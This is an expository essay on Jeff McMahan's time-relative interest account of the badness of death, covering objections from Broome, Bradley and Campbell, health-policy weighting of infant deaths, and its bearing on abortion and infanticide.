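# McMahan's early-death puzzle and the time-relative interest account

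## The death of a newborn and the death of a young adult

An infant seems to lose more by dying than a young adult does, because she has more life ahead of her. Yet many people judge the young adult's death to be worse. The philosopher John Broome calls this combination puzzling in *The Badness of Dying Early*.

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan defended the common judgement that a young adult's death is worse than a newborn's. He accepted that the newborn loses more, but said we must also weigh the loss by how strong a stake the one who dies has, at the time, in the future she loses. He argued that a newborn has only a small stake, because her mind has almost nothing in common with the mind of the adult she would become. He called this the time-relative interest account.

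The judgement McMahan defended is common but not universal. Solberg and Gamlund (2016), in *The badness of death and priorities in health*, collected statements of it from writers on ethics and health policy. Ronald Dworkin reported that most people find a three-year-old's death worse than an infant's, and an adolescent's worse still. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel thought the death of a woman of twenty intuitively worse than that of a girl of two months. Denny and Emanuel, however, called death in childhood particularly tragic because children lose more years than adults do. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel co-wrote both papers. None of these writers separated the loss to the child from the loss to parents and society, but the puzzle concerns only the loss to the child.

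### Death as a loss

Epicurus argued that death cannot be bad for the person who dies, because that person no longer exists once it has happened. The usual reply is the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel put in its modern form in 1970. It holds that death is bad for that person because it takes away the good life they would otherwise have had. Death can therefore be bad even if being dead is not unpleasant, and it need not be bad for a patient whose remaining life would hold only pain.

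The simplest way to measure the deprivation is the life comparative account. It takes the value of a person's whole actual life and subtracts the value of the life she would have had without that death. Suppose that every good year counts as one unit and that anyone who escapes an early death lives to eighty. Death at seventy then scores 70 − 80 = −10, and death at twenty scores 20 − 80 = −60, which fits the nearly universal view that the death at twenty is worse. Death at birth scores 0 − 80 = −80, which makes it worse than either.

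The ranking extends to deaths before birth, because the subtraction gives its largest result at the moment an individual begins to exist. If we begin at conception, the worst death is that of an embryo. McMahan thinks that we begin when the fetal brain acquires the capacity for consciousness, between 22 and 28 weeks after conception. In *Early Death and Later Suffering* (2019), he found it scarcely credible that death should be a greater misfortune for a fetus of 28 weeks than for a teenager. Solberg and Gamlund also draw attention to an odd jump in the account, since no one loses anything just before the individual exists, yet the loss is at its greatest a moment later.

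The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures ill health worldwide in lost years of healthy life, nevertheless relies on the life comparative account, applying it from birth onward. When Solberg and Gamlund wrote, the study counted 86 lost years for a death just after birth and none for a death just before.

### Miscarriage and Bradley's reply

McMahan argues from people's behavior that hardly anyone believes the earliest death is the worst. The bioethicist Joseph Millum quotes the argument (pages 165–166 of McMahan's book) at length in *Age and Death* (2015). McMahan says that most people think we begin to exist at conception, and that, on a conservative estimate, two of every three human conceptions end in natural death before birth. Anyone who accepted both claims and the life comparative account would have to regard miscarriage as a continuing disaster and would want a great effort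 to prevent it. Yet societies spend very little on preventing it, far less than on diseases, such as AIDS, that kill many fewer. McMahan concludes that few people see such a death as a grave misfortune, even though most believe that an embryo or fetus is already one of us.

Millum also notes that the United States had about 1,118,000 miscarriages and stillbirths in 2008, compared with about 2,472,000 other deaths. The National Institutes of Health had an annual budget of almost $31 billion. Roughly $1.3 billion of that went to its institute for child health, which spent a small fraction on preventing miscarriage. Spending is an indirect guide to belief, since many people may not know how common early miscarriage is, but the gap between the number of these losses and the spending on preventing miscarriage is large. Millum thinks that when people do grieve over an early miscarriage, they plausibly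 do so mainly for the sake of the prospective parents.

The life comparative account has a determined defender in Ben Bradley (2008), in *The Worst Time to Die*, who holds that death is typically worse the earlier it occurs. He took McMahan's main argument from a different passage, on page 171. There McMahan says that, if the earliest death really were the worst, it would be profoundly important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die within seconds of beginning to exist. Bradley's reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

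1. If the life comparative account is true, death at the very start of life is extremely bad for its victim.
2. Never coming into existence is bad for no one.
3. Given 2, if death at the very start is extremely bad, then it is extremely important to keep people from existing when they would die at once.
4. It is not extremely important to do that.
5. So the life comparative account is false.

Bradley rejects premise 3 because it holds only if great harms are always important to prevent, a principle he thinks no one should accept. An early death is harmful because it deprives the individual of a full life. Preventing the individual from existing does not provide that life, so it saves no one from the loss. He compares this to a case in which I cure you of a deadly disease and ten years later you die of something unrelated, losing ten more years you would otherwise have lived. My cure made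 that later loss possible, but you have no complaint against me, because you would not have had those years without the cure either.

Millum grants the point, and so in effect does McMahan, who writes in his own book (pp. 369–370) that we do not properly avoid the evil of losing further life by making sure that the possible victim gets no life at all. But Bradley considers only two options, preventing an existence and letting it end at once. Millum's repair adds a third, preventing the miscarriage so that the fetus lives. Doctors often cannot do this now, but governments could fund research that would let them do it later. If the life comparative account were true, a decision not to fund it would leave vast numbers of future individuals to suffer the worst of all deaths, yet hardly anyone sees research budgets that way. The repaired argument therefore starts from the low priority people give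 to preventing miscarriage, as McMahan's earlier passage does, and does not need premise 3.

A defender of the life comparative account can still say that the fetus suffers an immense harm which matters little morally, perhaps because a fetus has little moral status. Bradley raises this possibility in passing. Millum answers that we usually judge how much it matters to prevent a harm by how bad it is for someone, and that people do not seem to see miscarriage as a huge harm that they are entitled to ignore. This fairly describes how most people talk, but it does not settle the matter. Dennis McKerlie (2005), in a review essay also titled *The Ethics of Killing*, notes that McMahan's book contains a similar suggestion, that we may not recognise a baby as a suitable subject for a tragic loss. If moral status grew by degrees as the mind develops, the two approaches would rank deaths in much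 the same order, but they would differ in whether they discount the size of the harm or its importance.

### What makes it rational to care about one's own future

McMahan discounts the harm of a newborn's death, and he uses a theory of prudence to justify counting the same lost years for less when a newborn loses them. On the traditional view of prudence, I have a special, self-interested reason to care about a person's future because that person will be me. Identity is all or nothing, so a six-year-old and a sixty-year-old either are the same person or are not. If this concern is based on identity, then a newborn has exactly as much reason to care about her future years as an adult has to care about his.

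Derek Parfit argued against the traditional view with a case called Division. Identical triplets are in an accident. One of them, A, has an intact brain but a body beyond repair, while his brothers have sound bodies and ruined brains. A surgeon separates the two hemispheres of A's brain and puts one into each brother's head. Two people, B and C, wake up. In the version in McMahan's book, as Dossena (2024) recounts it in *O dano da morte*, each has A's memories, beliefs and character and believes that he is A.

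People can survive with one hemisphere. If the surgeon had transplanted only one and the other had perished, A would have lived on in the body of the brother who received it. If both transplants succeed, A cannot be both B and C, because they are two different people, and he cannot be only one of them, because nothing favours either over the other. Parfit concludes that A has ceased to exist. Yet A would be wrong to view the operation beforehand as he would view ordinary death. Pedro Galvão (2022), in *Morte, Privação e Identidade Pessoal*, illustrates this by supposing that a torturer is waiting for B and C. A surely has a self-interested kind of reason to stop the torture. If so, this kind of concern can be rational without identity, so identity cannot be what makes it rational.

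The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was not fully persuaded. McMahan has to describe a form of concern that feels exactly like concern for oneself but need not have oneself as its object, and the reviewer doubted that anyone has such a concern without tacitly supposing that identity is somehow involved. Division also shows at most that concern can be rational without identity. The case of the newborn requires the further claim that, where identity does hold, a weak psychological link makes concern less rational, and division does not show this.

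For that step McMahan turns to the relations that normally hold within a single life, which he calls the prudential unity relations. In his 2023 essay McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, lists three:

- *Psychological connections* are direct links, such as an experience and a later memory of it, a desire and its later satisfaction, or a belief or character trait that persists.
- *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of such links. A woman of fifty may have forgotten everything that happened when she was ten, but she remembers being thirty, and at thirty she remembered being ten.
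- *Continuity of consciousness* holds as long as the same brain keeps its capacity for consciousness, whatever happens to its contents.

In his early work, Parfit recognised only psychological connections and continuity, however they came about. If a machine painlessly destroyed my body and at the same moment created a perfect replica, Parfit would say this was as good for me as ordinary survival. McMahan disagrees because he counts two mental states as connected only when they belong to the same functioning brain, so on his view the replica's future would give me nothing to look forward to or fear on my own account.

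McMahan also departs from Parfit by adding continuity of consciousness. Suppose a process will erase all my memories, beliefs and desires while my brain stays conscious, and torture will begin as soon as it finishes. McMahan thinks I would be right to fear the torture, although no psychological connection or chain of connections would join me to the victim. He adds that this continuity alone supports much weaker concern, if any, about future benefits, especially distant ones.

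Connections and continuity come in degrees. McMahan combines them in what he calls psychological unity, which he defines by three factors (*The Ethics of Killing*, pp. 74–75). Unity between two times is greater when a larger share of mental life lasts from one to the other, when that mental life is richer, and when the earlier and later states refer to each other more, as an intention refers to the act that carries it out. A newborn has only weak unity with her later self on all three factors. She has little mental life, almost none of it would persist in recognisable form, and she has no intentions for her later years, when she would not remember this time. McMahan writes that the future she loses "might just as well have belonged to someone else" (p. 170), which makes a very early death close to never existing.

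### The Cure

Parfit could easily explain why these psychological links matter so much, because he took identity itself to consist in them. McMahan holds instead that I continue to exist as long as enough of my brain remains able to produce consciousness, and by that test a late fetus and the adult it becomes are fully the same individual. *Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis* argues that, for this reason, his theories of identity and of the badness of death fit together unstably. McKerlie observes that McMahan defends the importance of the psychological links with examples, above all one he calls The Cure (pages 77 and 78 of the book).

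In Galvão's telling, you have a disease that will cause no symptoms and then kill you suddenly in five years. A treatment started within days will cure it, and you can then expect several decades of happy life. But the treatment will permanently erase all your memories and radically alter your personality, giving you a different temperament and different tastes, plans and convictions. Should you take it, considering only your own good?

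If identity were the basis for concern about one's own future, the patient should clearly accept the treatment. She survives it, since her brain does, and decades of happiness are better than five years. Galvão would nonetheless refuse, and he reports that most people he has asked would too. Leibniz similarly thought, in the seventeenth century, that a man would have no reason to want the throne of China if he had to forget everything he had been in order to get it.

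The case matters because it puts an adult in something like the newborn's position. A long and happy future would be hers, but almost nothing in her present mind would continue into it. If she may reasonably prefer five years closely connected to her present mind, then the strength of the connection affects how much a future is worth to someone now, and the discount for newborns is not a special rule about babies. The case gives only partial support, however, because an adult who refuses the longer future may want to finish her work or go on loving the people she loves, and a newborn has no such projects or attachments. The intuition may therefore rest partly on what the adult would be giving up in the present.

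### The weighted loss

McMahan makes the strength of an interest depend on two variables: the size of the future benefit or harm, and the strength of the prudential unity relations between the individual now and the same individual when it arrives. The time-relative interest account then measures the misfortune of a death by the interest in living on that it frustrates. Ehlert (2024), in *Severity and death*, writes this as well-being lost multiplied by the strength of the relations. McMahan says only that the misfortune is a function of the two, so multiplication is the simplest reading and not the only one. Taken year by year it becomes:

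I(t) = Σ g(s) × r(t, s)

Here t is the time of death, g(s) is the good that a later year s would have contained, and r(t, s) is the strength, between 0 and 1, of the relations between the individual at t and the same individual in year s. The sum runs over all the years the individual loses by dying. If r is always 1, the formula gives the life comparative account.

Applying a single average weight to all the lost years shows how the ranking can reverse. If the newborn's weight is 0.25 and the twenty-year-old's is 0.9, both invented figures, the newborn's interest in living on is 80 × 0.25 = 20 and the young adult's is 60 × 0.9 = 54. With the young adult's weight at 0.9, his death remains the greater misfortune as long as the newborn's weight is below 0.675. Solberg and Gamlund published a similar calculation with stipulated weights of 0.5 for an infant and 1 for a fifteen-year-old, which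 gives 86 × 0.5 = 43 against 71 × 1 = 71. They say more thinking is needed about how to set the weights.

The same arithmetic reveals a difficulty in The Cure. Suppose that bare continuity of the brain has a weight of 0.05. Five years without treatment come to 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, and forty years with it come to 40 × 0.05 = 2, so the patient should refuse. But Galvão changes the case so that the treatment brings centuries of healthy life. Four hundred years at 0.05 come to 20, so by this arithmetic she should accept. Galvão thinks she should still refuse, and concludes that continuity of the brain deserves no weight at all. McMahan could reply that the weight may be zero for distant benefits, since he has doubted that bare continuity supports any concern about them. He would then need to explain why it supports fear of imminent torture.

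Julian Kanu has proposed a rival "biological account of death" that also explains the badness of death in terms of deprivation. He argues that it better handles the case of an infant in a coma, because intuitively death would seriously harm the infant, and the time-relative interest account cannot accommodate this. *Against the biological account of death (2026)* replies that there is reason to doubt this intuition, and that McMahan's account accommodates other intuitions that Kanu's cannot.

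Over a whole life the weighted loss first rises and then falls. The weights in this table are again invented.

| Age at death | Good years lost | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely conscious fetus | 80 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Newborn | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 5 | 75 | 0.6 | 45 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.85 | 59.5 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.9 | 27 |
| 70 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |

The curve rises as long as the weight grows by a larger percentage each year than the remaining life shrinks. A ten-year-old with seventy years left loses about 1.4 per cent of her remaining years each year, so the misfortune of her death keeps growing only if her psychological ties to her future strengthen faster than that. The age at which the curve peaks depends on how early the mind matures in the relevant respects. Solberg and Gamlund put the peak at around ten. Millum thinks that a normal five-year-old, who understands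 past and future, forms friendships and can be afraid of death, is already mature enough in these respects. If the weight at five were 0.9, the table would peak at that age, with a value of 67.5. McMahan is unsure whether there is a peak or a plateau, and allows that it may come before adolescence (p. 184).

McMahan had already proposed this weighting in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), where lost goods count for more the closer the psychological connections between the person at death and the person who would have enjoyed them. He also proposed there that a death is worse the more the victim had desired the lost goods and had invested in the future. In his 2002 book, he uses both points to discount the death of a fetus or infant, who has no desires about the future and no investment in it. He discounts it further because there is no life story for death to interrupt. McKerlie doubts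 this last discount, since a life with no story at all seems worse than one with an interrupted story. Dossena notes that McMahan leaves these extra factors aside in his later work.

Some of them can still support gradualism, the view that death becomes a greater misfortune as a young mind develops, without a theory of prudential unity. Peter Singer holds that killing a person normally thwarts a wide range of preferences about the future, and these preferences develop gradually in childhood. Joel Feinberg ranks a person's larger aims, such as writing a book or raising a family, above the basic conditions of welfare that serve them, and very young children have no such aims. Millum points out that both views yield a curve of the same general shape, so a reader who rejects what McMahan says about Division or The Cure can still think the newborn's death is the lesser misfortune.

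## Doctors choosing between deaths at different ages

If a newborn's death is a lesser misfortune than a young adult's, a doctor who can save only one of them has a reason to save the adult. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome changed the timing of this choice and argued that McMahan's account then leads to contradictory advice. In his example, a newborn and a young adult each have a disease that will kill them in thirty years unless a doctor treats it now. Both will be healthy until then, and the doctor can treat only one.

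Suppose that the adult is twenty, that either patient would live to eighty if cured, and that we use the earlier invented weights (0.25 for a newborn, 0.9 for an adult). The newborn stands to lose the fifty years after she turns thirty, and her present interest in them is 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. The adult stands to lose the thirty years after he turns fifty, and his present interest in them is 30 × 0.9 = 27, so the doctor should treat him. Thirty years later, the younger patient's interest has grown to 50 × 0.9 = 45 while the older patient's is still 27, so the doctor should reverse the decision if possible. Broome called this incoherent.

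Millum replies that what matters is the patient's interest at the time of death, whenever the treatment takes place. On this view, the doctor compares 45 with 27 from the start, treats the baby and never has a reason to change her mind. Millum compares two people who plant bombs in a kindergarten, one set to explode tomorrow and the other in six years. They are equally guilty of murder, although the second bomb's victims do not exist when it is planted. McMahan reports that he and Broome agreed in 2013 that the objection had rested on a misreading.

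### The infant who will die at thirty-five

McMahan uses a case called Choice between Deaths to discuss a problem with measuring the interest at the time of death. A day-old infant will die unless a doctor saves him, but if she does, his incurable condition will kill him at about thirty-five. Dying now would deprive him of thirty-five years at a weight of 0.25, a weighted loss of 8.75. Dying at thirty-five would deprive him of forty-five years at a weight of 0.9, a weighted loss of 40.5. A doctor who wanted only to minimize the misfortune of his death would therefore let him die in infancy.

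McMahan thinks the doctor should save the infant. The infant has only a weak present interest in living, but he will never have a later interest that an early death would have served better. In Broome's case, both patients will be alive in thirty years whichever one the doctor treats, so both will have the later interest. Here, by contrast, the doctor can avoid frustrating the later interest only by letting the infant die before he has it, which does him no good.

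The life comparative account faces the same difficulty. In *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, Tim Campbell (2019) imagines that someone saves him from death and he lives ten more years, then dies when he would otherwise have lived another twenty. His actual death deprives him of twenty years and the earlier one would have deprived him of only ten, yet the rescuer plainly did him a favour. On either account, then, a doctor should not simply aim for the smallest misfortune.

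### Broome's later objections

In 2019 Broome distinguished two readings of McMahan's account and raised a problem for each. On one reading, a person's interest in avoiding a particular death can be stronger at one age than at another. In McMahan's retelling of Broome's example, a woman will have a disease at ninety that will kill her painlessly unless she accepts a painful treatment, which would give her five more years. At ninety her ties to herself at ninety-five are weak, because failing short-term memory will have wiped out most of what she experienced at ninety, so refusing is in her interest. At thirty she has close ties to herself at ninety-five, when she will remember much of her life at thirty, so it is in her interest to have the treatment later, and even to make sure that she cannot refuse it. Broome denies that what she ought to do at one age can be to stop herself from doing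 what she ought to do at another.

McMahan objects that the case is impossible, since any memory of being thirty that she has at ninety-five must already be in her brain at ninety. But he accepts that present and later interests could conflict, and thinks it can be rational to act against an interest one will have later. Ronald Dworkin described an intellectual who signs a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she becomes demented, although she might by then be content and have an interest in surviving. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who binds himself to give away the estates he will inherit, because he expects his ideals to fade. The Russian is a weak parallel because he acts for his ideals, whereas both conflicting interests in the dementia case concern the woman's own good.

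On the other reading, an interest in avoiding a death is equally strong at every age. Broome argues that this leads to a cycle among three lives. If each life is written as the well-being in each successive period, (1, −1, 4) is better than (1, 1, 1), which is better than (1), which is better than (1, −1, 4). The last step depends on the discount. It holds, for example, if at the end of the first period the person gives full weight to the second period and a weight of 0.2 to the third.

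| Life | Total well-being | Weighted interest in what follows the first period |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 4) | 4 | −1 + 4 × 0.2 = −0.2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2 |
| (1) | 1 | 0 |

Neither the column of totals nor the column of weighted interests contains a cycle. A cycle appears only if we take the first two comparisons from the totals and the third from the weighted interests. McMahan's reply is that this combines answers to two different questions: which whole life is better, and whether going on living is in someone's interest at a given time.

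The reply removes the cycle, but it has a drawback. Broome thinks a theory of how bad death is should follow from a theory of how good lives are. McMahan's is a theory of what it is rational to care about at particular times, so it does not by itself rank the outcomes a doctor must choose between.

Broome also suggests that anyone who accepts time-relative interests should count backward-looking ones. Judged from his present interests, dying in infancy would have been a great loss to him. McMahan answers that nobody can ever have such an interest frustrated, because an infant who dies never becomes the adult who would hold it. If such interests did count against letting infants die, they would count against contraception too.

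### Death and disability

Health planners must also compare deaths with illnesses that do not kill. Many use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. Millum supposes that doctors can save a newborn only by leaving her with a permanent disability that makes each year worth half a healthy one. If a healthy life lasts eighty years, her death comes to 80 × 0.25 = 20 DALYs and her lifelong disability to 80 × 0.5 = 40. Living with the disability then looks twice as bad for her as dying, although her life would be worth living.

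Discounting only her death is a mistake, because while her survival is in question, she is as weakly tied to a future with the disability as to a healthy one. The disability should therefore also be weighted by 0.25, which gives it a badness of 80 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10. Her death has a badness of 20, so it is worse for her than the disability, and the doctors should save her.

The right figure is 40 for a child who will live whatever the doctors do, because the disability will affect her at ages when she has a full stake in her own life. This matters when doctors choose between different children, as in Millum's example of a hospital that is short of a drug for an illness that kills some newborns and permanently blinds others. If blindness also halves the value of a year, giving a dose to a child who would otherwise go blind averts 40 DALYs, while giving it to one who would otherwise die averts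 only 20. Saving one child's sight is then worth twice as much as saving another child's life, even though death would be twice as bad as blindness for either child.

Millum welcomes this result because he thinks such cases should be expected by anyone who believes some deaths are worse than others and that death and disability are comparable. He adds that the dying children are plausibly worse off, which may be a reason to treat them first. Someone who finds the result absurd could equally take it as evidence against the discount.

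### The Three-Option Case

In Millum's example the same disability comes to 10 or to 40, depending on whether the child's survival is at stake. Campbell shows that this kind of dependence can produce a cycle. He starts from a judgement that McMahan supports with a case called Choice between Lives, which Ehlert recounts. A woman of thirty-five is about to give birth, and a doctor can save either her, for another thirty-five years, or the fetus, who has an incurable condition and would die at thirty-five. Each stands to lose thirty-five years, so the life comparative account is indifferent, but McMahan thinks the doctor should save the woman. Campbell turns the underlying thought into a principle and sets two others beside it, each holding when all else is equal:

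- *Young Adults over Newborns*: we ought to save one person from dying as a young adult rather than another from dying as a newborn, even if the newborn would gain twice as many good years.
- *Saving Newborns from Death*: we ought to save a newborn rather than let it die, even if it will then die at thirty.
- *Weak Life Extension*: we ought to give one newborn eighty years of life rather than give another newborn seventy.

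Alex and Ben are newborns with a fatal disease, and we can deliver only one of three medicines to their clinic. All the years they would gain are good ones.

| Medicine | Alex's age at death | Ben's age at death |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 80 |
| Y | 30 | 80 |
| Z | 70 | 0 |

If only X and Y are available, we ought to choose Y, because Ben lives to eighty either way and Alex gains thirty years. If only Y and Z are available, Young Adults over Newborns implies that we ought to choose Z, which saves Alex from dying at thirty but lets Ben die as a newborn. If only X and Z are available, we ought to choose X, because Ben's eighty years are more than Alex's seventy. So we ought to choose Z over Y, Y over X, and X over Z. This violates acyclicity, the requirement that if we ought to choose *a* rather than *b*, and *b* rather than *c*, then it is not the case that we ought to choose *c* rather than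 *a*.

The weighted formula yields the same cycle. If Y is chosen over X, Alex gains 30 × 0.25 = 7.5. If Z is chosen over Y, Alex gains 40 × 0.9 = 36 and Ben loses 80 × 0.25 = 20. If X is chosen over Z, Ben gains 20 and Alex loses 70 × 0.25 = 17.5. The 36 depends on measuring Alex's interest at thirty, as the reply to Broome's first case requires. If we used Alex's weight as a newborn, his forty years would come to 10, Y would rank above Z, and the cycle would disappear. But then Broome's doctor would again have a reason to reverse her decision after thirty years.

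Campbell thinks we should give up Young Adults over Newborns. McMahan himself accepts that we should save newborns, and even people who think a life of thousands of years would become meaningless can agree that eighty good years are better than seventy. Someone who keeps all three principles might also be open to exploitation. She would pay a little each time to exchange X for Y, Y for Z, and Z for X, ending where she began but with less money.

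Campbell admits that careful planning might avoid this trap, so he adds a second argument about choosing when all three medicines are available. Contraction consistency requires that if we ought to choose an option from a larger set, we ought still to choose it when some of the other options are removed. Every answer breaks this rule. If we ought to choose Z from the three, we ought still to choose it when Y is removed, but X beats Z. Similarly, Y loses to Z when X is removed, and X loses to Y when Z is removed.

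### Why McMahan chooses Y

McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* accepts the cycle, rejects both requirements as universal rules, and holds that Y is the right choice among the three. He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of benefit. A benefit is comparative if not receiving it would have been worse for the person, and noncomparative if its absence would have been worse for no one, as when we bring someone into existence with a good life. McMahan assumes that we have a reason to give both kinds, but a weaker one to give noncomparative benefits.

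McMahan's 2023 essay defends this difference in strength with another choice. We can either save a sixty-year-old stranger, who will then live to eighty, or cause a person who will live to eighty to exist instead of a different person who would have died at sixty. Both acts require the same sacrifice from us and add twenty years of life, but McMahan expects most people to see a stronger reason to save the stranger, because only the stranger would be worse off if we did nothing.

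To apply the distinction, McMahan replaces death at age 0 with never existing. On his account this makes no real difference if the death comes immediately after the individual begins to exist, when it has no stake in its future. When the alternative is X, Alex's thirty years in Y are then a noncomparative benefit, a life instead of no life. When the alternative is Z, Y gives him an early death that deprives him of forty more years. In the choice between Y and Z, Alex's forty years are a comparative benefit and Ben's eighty a noncomparative one, so Z is right if comparative benefits count for more than twice as much as noncomparative ones. Between X and Z both benefits are noncomparative, so the longer life is the right choice. The judgements form a cycle because how much the same years count depends on the alternative.

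When all three options are available, McMahan favours Y because it gives the greatest total benefit (110 years of life, compared with 80 in X and 70 in Z) and is good for both children. Alex could complain that he would have lived to 70 in Z. McMahan thinks this complaint is unreasonable because, if we ruled out Y for Alex's sake, we should then choose X, in which he dies at once.

But we can also narrow the options in a different order. X is no better than Y for Ben and leaves Alex with thirty fewer years, so it seems natural to rule it out first. McMahan agrees that Z is the right choice between the remaining two. His argument against Alex's complaint works only if we drop Y first, and he gives no independent reason for doing so. Campbell shows how odd the result is by supposing that we are fetching the medicine for Z when the medicine for X becomes available. On McMahan's view, we should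 then put the first medicine back and fetch the one for Y. Alex will die at thirty instead of seventy because the medicine for X became available, even though nobody will use it.

McMahan answers that the new option changes Alex's position. With only Y and Z available, Alex will become an adult whatever we do, and choosing Z is like saving an adult instead of creating a new person. Once X is possible, Alex's existence as an adult depends on our choice, just as Ben's does. Campbell objects that this cannot excuse frustrating Alex's interest at thirty. If we create a person and can give her either thirty years or seventy, we have a strong reason to give her seventy, even though her interest in the extra years exists only because we created her. McMahan agrees but says other considerations outweigh this reason in the Three-Option Case.

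The comparison with never existing is also less exact for Campbell's newborns, who have a slight stake in their future. If the adult weight is 0.9, the cycle arises for any newborn weight below 0.45, so it does not require that newborns have no stake. But as the newborn weight rises, an early death resembles never having existed less closely.

The reversal would seldom arise in a real clinic. Doctors who have the medicine for Y can usually withhold it from Alex, which produces the same outcome as X, so they will rarely have to choose between Y and Z alone. If Alex were already thirty, his dying in infancy would no longer be possible, and McMahan's advice to save him over a newborn would stand. Cycles also arise outside McMahan's account. Campbell cites work by Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, who showed that a ban on discriminating against disabled patients can lead to them. The Three-Option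 Case is therefore a real theoretical problem for the account, but it does not refute it.

### Counting infant deaths in health policy

Giving less weight to early deaths could change health priorities because so many people die very young. Millum's *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death* cites 2010 figures for sub-Saharan Africa from the Global Burden of Disease study. About 2 million children died in their first year, nearly 800,000 of them in their first week, and roughly 1.2 million more died in the next four years. If each of the 2 million infant deaths counts as 86 lost years, Solberg and Gamlund's illustrative weight of 0.5 would remove about 86 million lost years from the total.

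McMahan recounts in his *Foreword* to *Saving People from the Harm of Death* (2019) that the study's researchers at first gave different weights to years lived at different ages and discounted future years. This let them treat an adolescent's death as worse than a newborn's. They later dropped both adjustments and adopted the life comparative account. Solberg and Gamlund note that McMahan's account would produce a curve much like the study's earlier one, but for a different reason.

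Planners would need numerical weights to use the account, but Millum doubts that anyone can fix them precisely. Several theories support discounting early deaths, their key terms are vague, and nobody has worked out how much self-awareness should count relative to, say, a developed life story. He tentatively proposes that death should begin to count at 28 weeks of gestation, with the weight close to its maximum by 18 to 24 months and at its maximum by the age of five. He would rather overvalue young lives than undervalue them. Under his proposal, the discount would fall mainly on deaths before the second birthday.

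Ehlert concludes that the time-relative interest account is currently hard to use in health care because it fits neither of the two main measures of illness severity. The first is the number of healthy years a patient loses, which matches the life comparative account. The second is the share of her remaining healthy years that she loses.

In *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability*, Wilkinson (2026) uses the account only to judge who is worst off. He starts from Parfit's view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If we judge how badly off people are by their whole lives, those who die before or soon after birth seem to have the strongest claim. Wilkinson instead proposes "time-relative priority", which favours people who are badly off now or in a period to which they have strong psychological ties. A five-year-old with a life-threatening illness then has a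 stronger claim than an infant, and an infant has a stronger claim than a fetus. Unlike Solberg and Gamlund's weighting, this approach does not reduce the number of healthy years that a treatment is counted as gaining.

Wilkinson applies this to spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. A gene therapy for it costs about $2 million per patient. The United Kingdom funds it for most infants who have symptoms of type 1, which usually kills within a year if untreated, but not for those with type 0, a rarer form that weakens the muscles before birth. Infants with type 0 are more severely ill, but those who fall ill later have a stronger interest in continuing to live. Wilkinson thinks policymakers must balance these considerations and should give some extra weight to severity, though this may not change the decision to fund treatment for type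 1 but not type 0.

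## Killing a fetus and injuring one

The philosopher Don Marquis argued that killing an adult is seriously wrong because it takes away a future of experiences, projects and activities, and that abortion is seriously wrong for the same reason, since a normal fetus has such a future. In his 2002 book, McMahan replies that Marquis can explain why killing a person is worse than killing an animal only if the seriousness of the wrong depends on the size of the loss. A late abortion would then be worse than killing an adult, because the fetus loses more. Hardly anyone believes this, and even most opponents of abortion accept abortion in some cases, such as after rape or when the pregnancy threatens the woman's life.

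McMahan treats early and late abortions differently. He holds that none of us exists before consciousness is possible, and in the book he cautiously puts that point at twenty weeks. An abortion before then kills a human organism but not one of us, so he compares it with contraception. When he wrote, about 99 per cent of abortions in the United States took place before twenty weeks. On his view, a later abortion does kill one of us, but the fetus has almost no time-relative interest in continuing to live.

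McMahan's account also avoids a sudden change in how wrong abortion is. He finds it implausible that an abortion could be harmless 139 days after conception and gravely wrong a day later. On his view a victim appears at about that time, but its interest in living is tiny at first and grows only a little before birth. He cites a 1998 American poll as evidence that people think later abortions are worse. In that poll, 61 per cent wanted abortion to be legal in the first three months of pregnancy, 15 per cent in the next three and 7 per cent in the last three. His account explains only part of this pattern, because support fell most between the first and second periods, yet on his view no one exists for roughly the first half of the second period.

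### The two-tiered account

McMahan imagines a man who has at most a day to live and will spend it lying in bed. His interest in living is weak, but killing him would still be seriously wrong. So how bad death is for someone does not always determine how wrong it is to kill them.

McMahan's solution is the Two-Tiered Account, on which killing a person is wrong because it fails to respect him, and is equally wrong however much good his future holds. For beings below what McMahan calls the threshold of respect, the wrongness of killing depends mainly on the strength of the victim's interest in living, which the interests of others can outweigh. A being rises above the threshold only by having psychological capacities such as self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy, not by being human or having the potential to become a person. McMahan compares a fetus to the first few brush strokes of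 Rembrandt's 1669 self-portrait, which had the potential to become a great painting but did not yet have its value.

The position of the threshold is less clear. If respect requires autonomy, a four-year-old may fall below it, although killing a four-year-old seems at least as wrong as killing an adult. McMahan therefore suggests that the threshold is a broad band in which beings have an intermediate status. Children enter it sometime after their first year or two and leave it by about six or seven. The higher primates may belong there too. He leaves open how we should judge killing in this band. Palacios-González (2015), in *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs*, argues that we should give such borderline beings the full protection of persons. Neither proposal would protect a fetus, because its mind is simpler than that of many adult animals.

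### Infanticide

A newborn also falls below the threshold. In *Time-Relative Interests and Abortion*, S. Matthew Liao (2007) argues that if the time-relative interest account permits abortion, it also permits infanticide. He denies that the account can explain why even early abortion is permissible, and concludes that abortion needs a different defence. McMahan has one for early abortions, since he holds that no one yet exists whom they could harm. But he accepts much of the point about infanticide. Birth itself changes only where the child is, and a baby born prematurely may be less developed than a fetus still in the womb.

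McMahan thinks infanticide is still usually harder to justify than abortion. A baby's mind develops quickly once it is exposed to the world, which strengthens its interest in living, and it soon forms ties with its parents. The reasons for killing it are also usually weaker, because other people can care for a baby, whereas a fetus depends on one woman's body.

McMahan gives a case in which these differences are all slight or absent. A woman with no family or friends dies giving birth to a healthy child. In the same hospital, three five-year-olds will die without organ transplants, and the newborn's organs could save them. On his account, killing the newborn seems permissible, other things being equal, because its interest in living is much weaker than theirs. McMahan admits that he cannot accept this "without significant misgivings and considerable unease."

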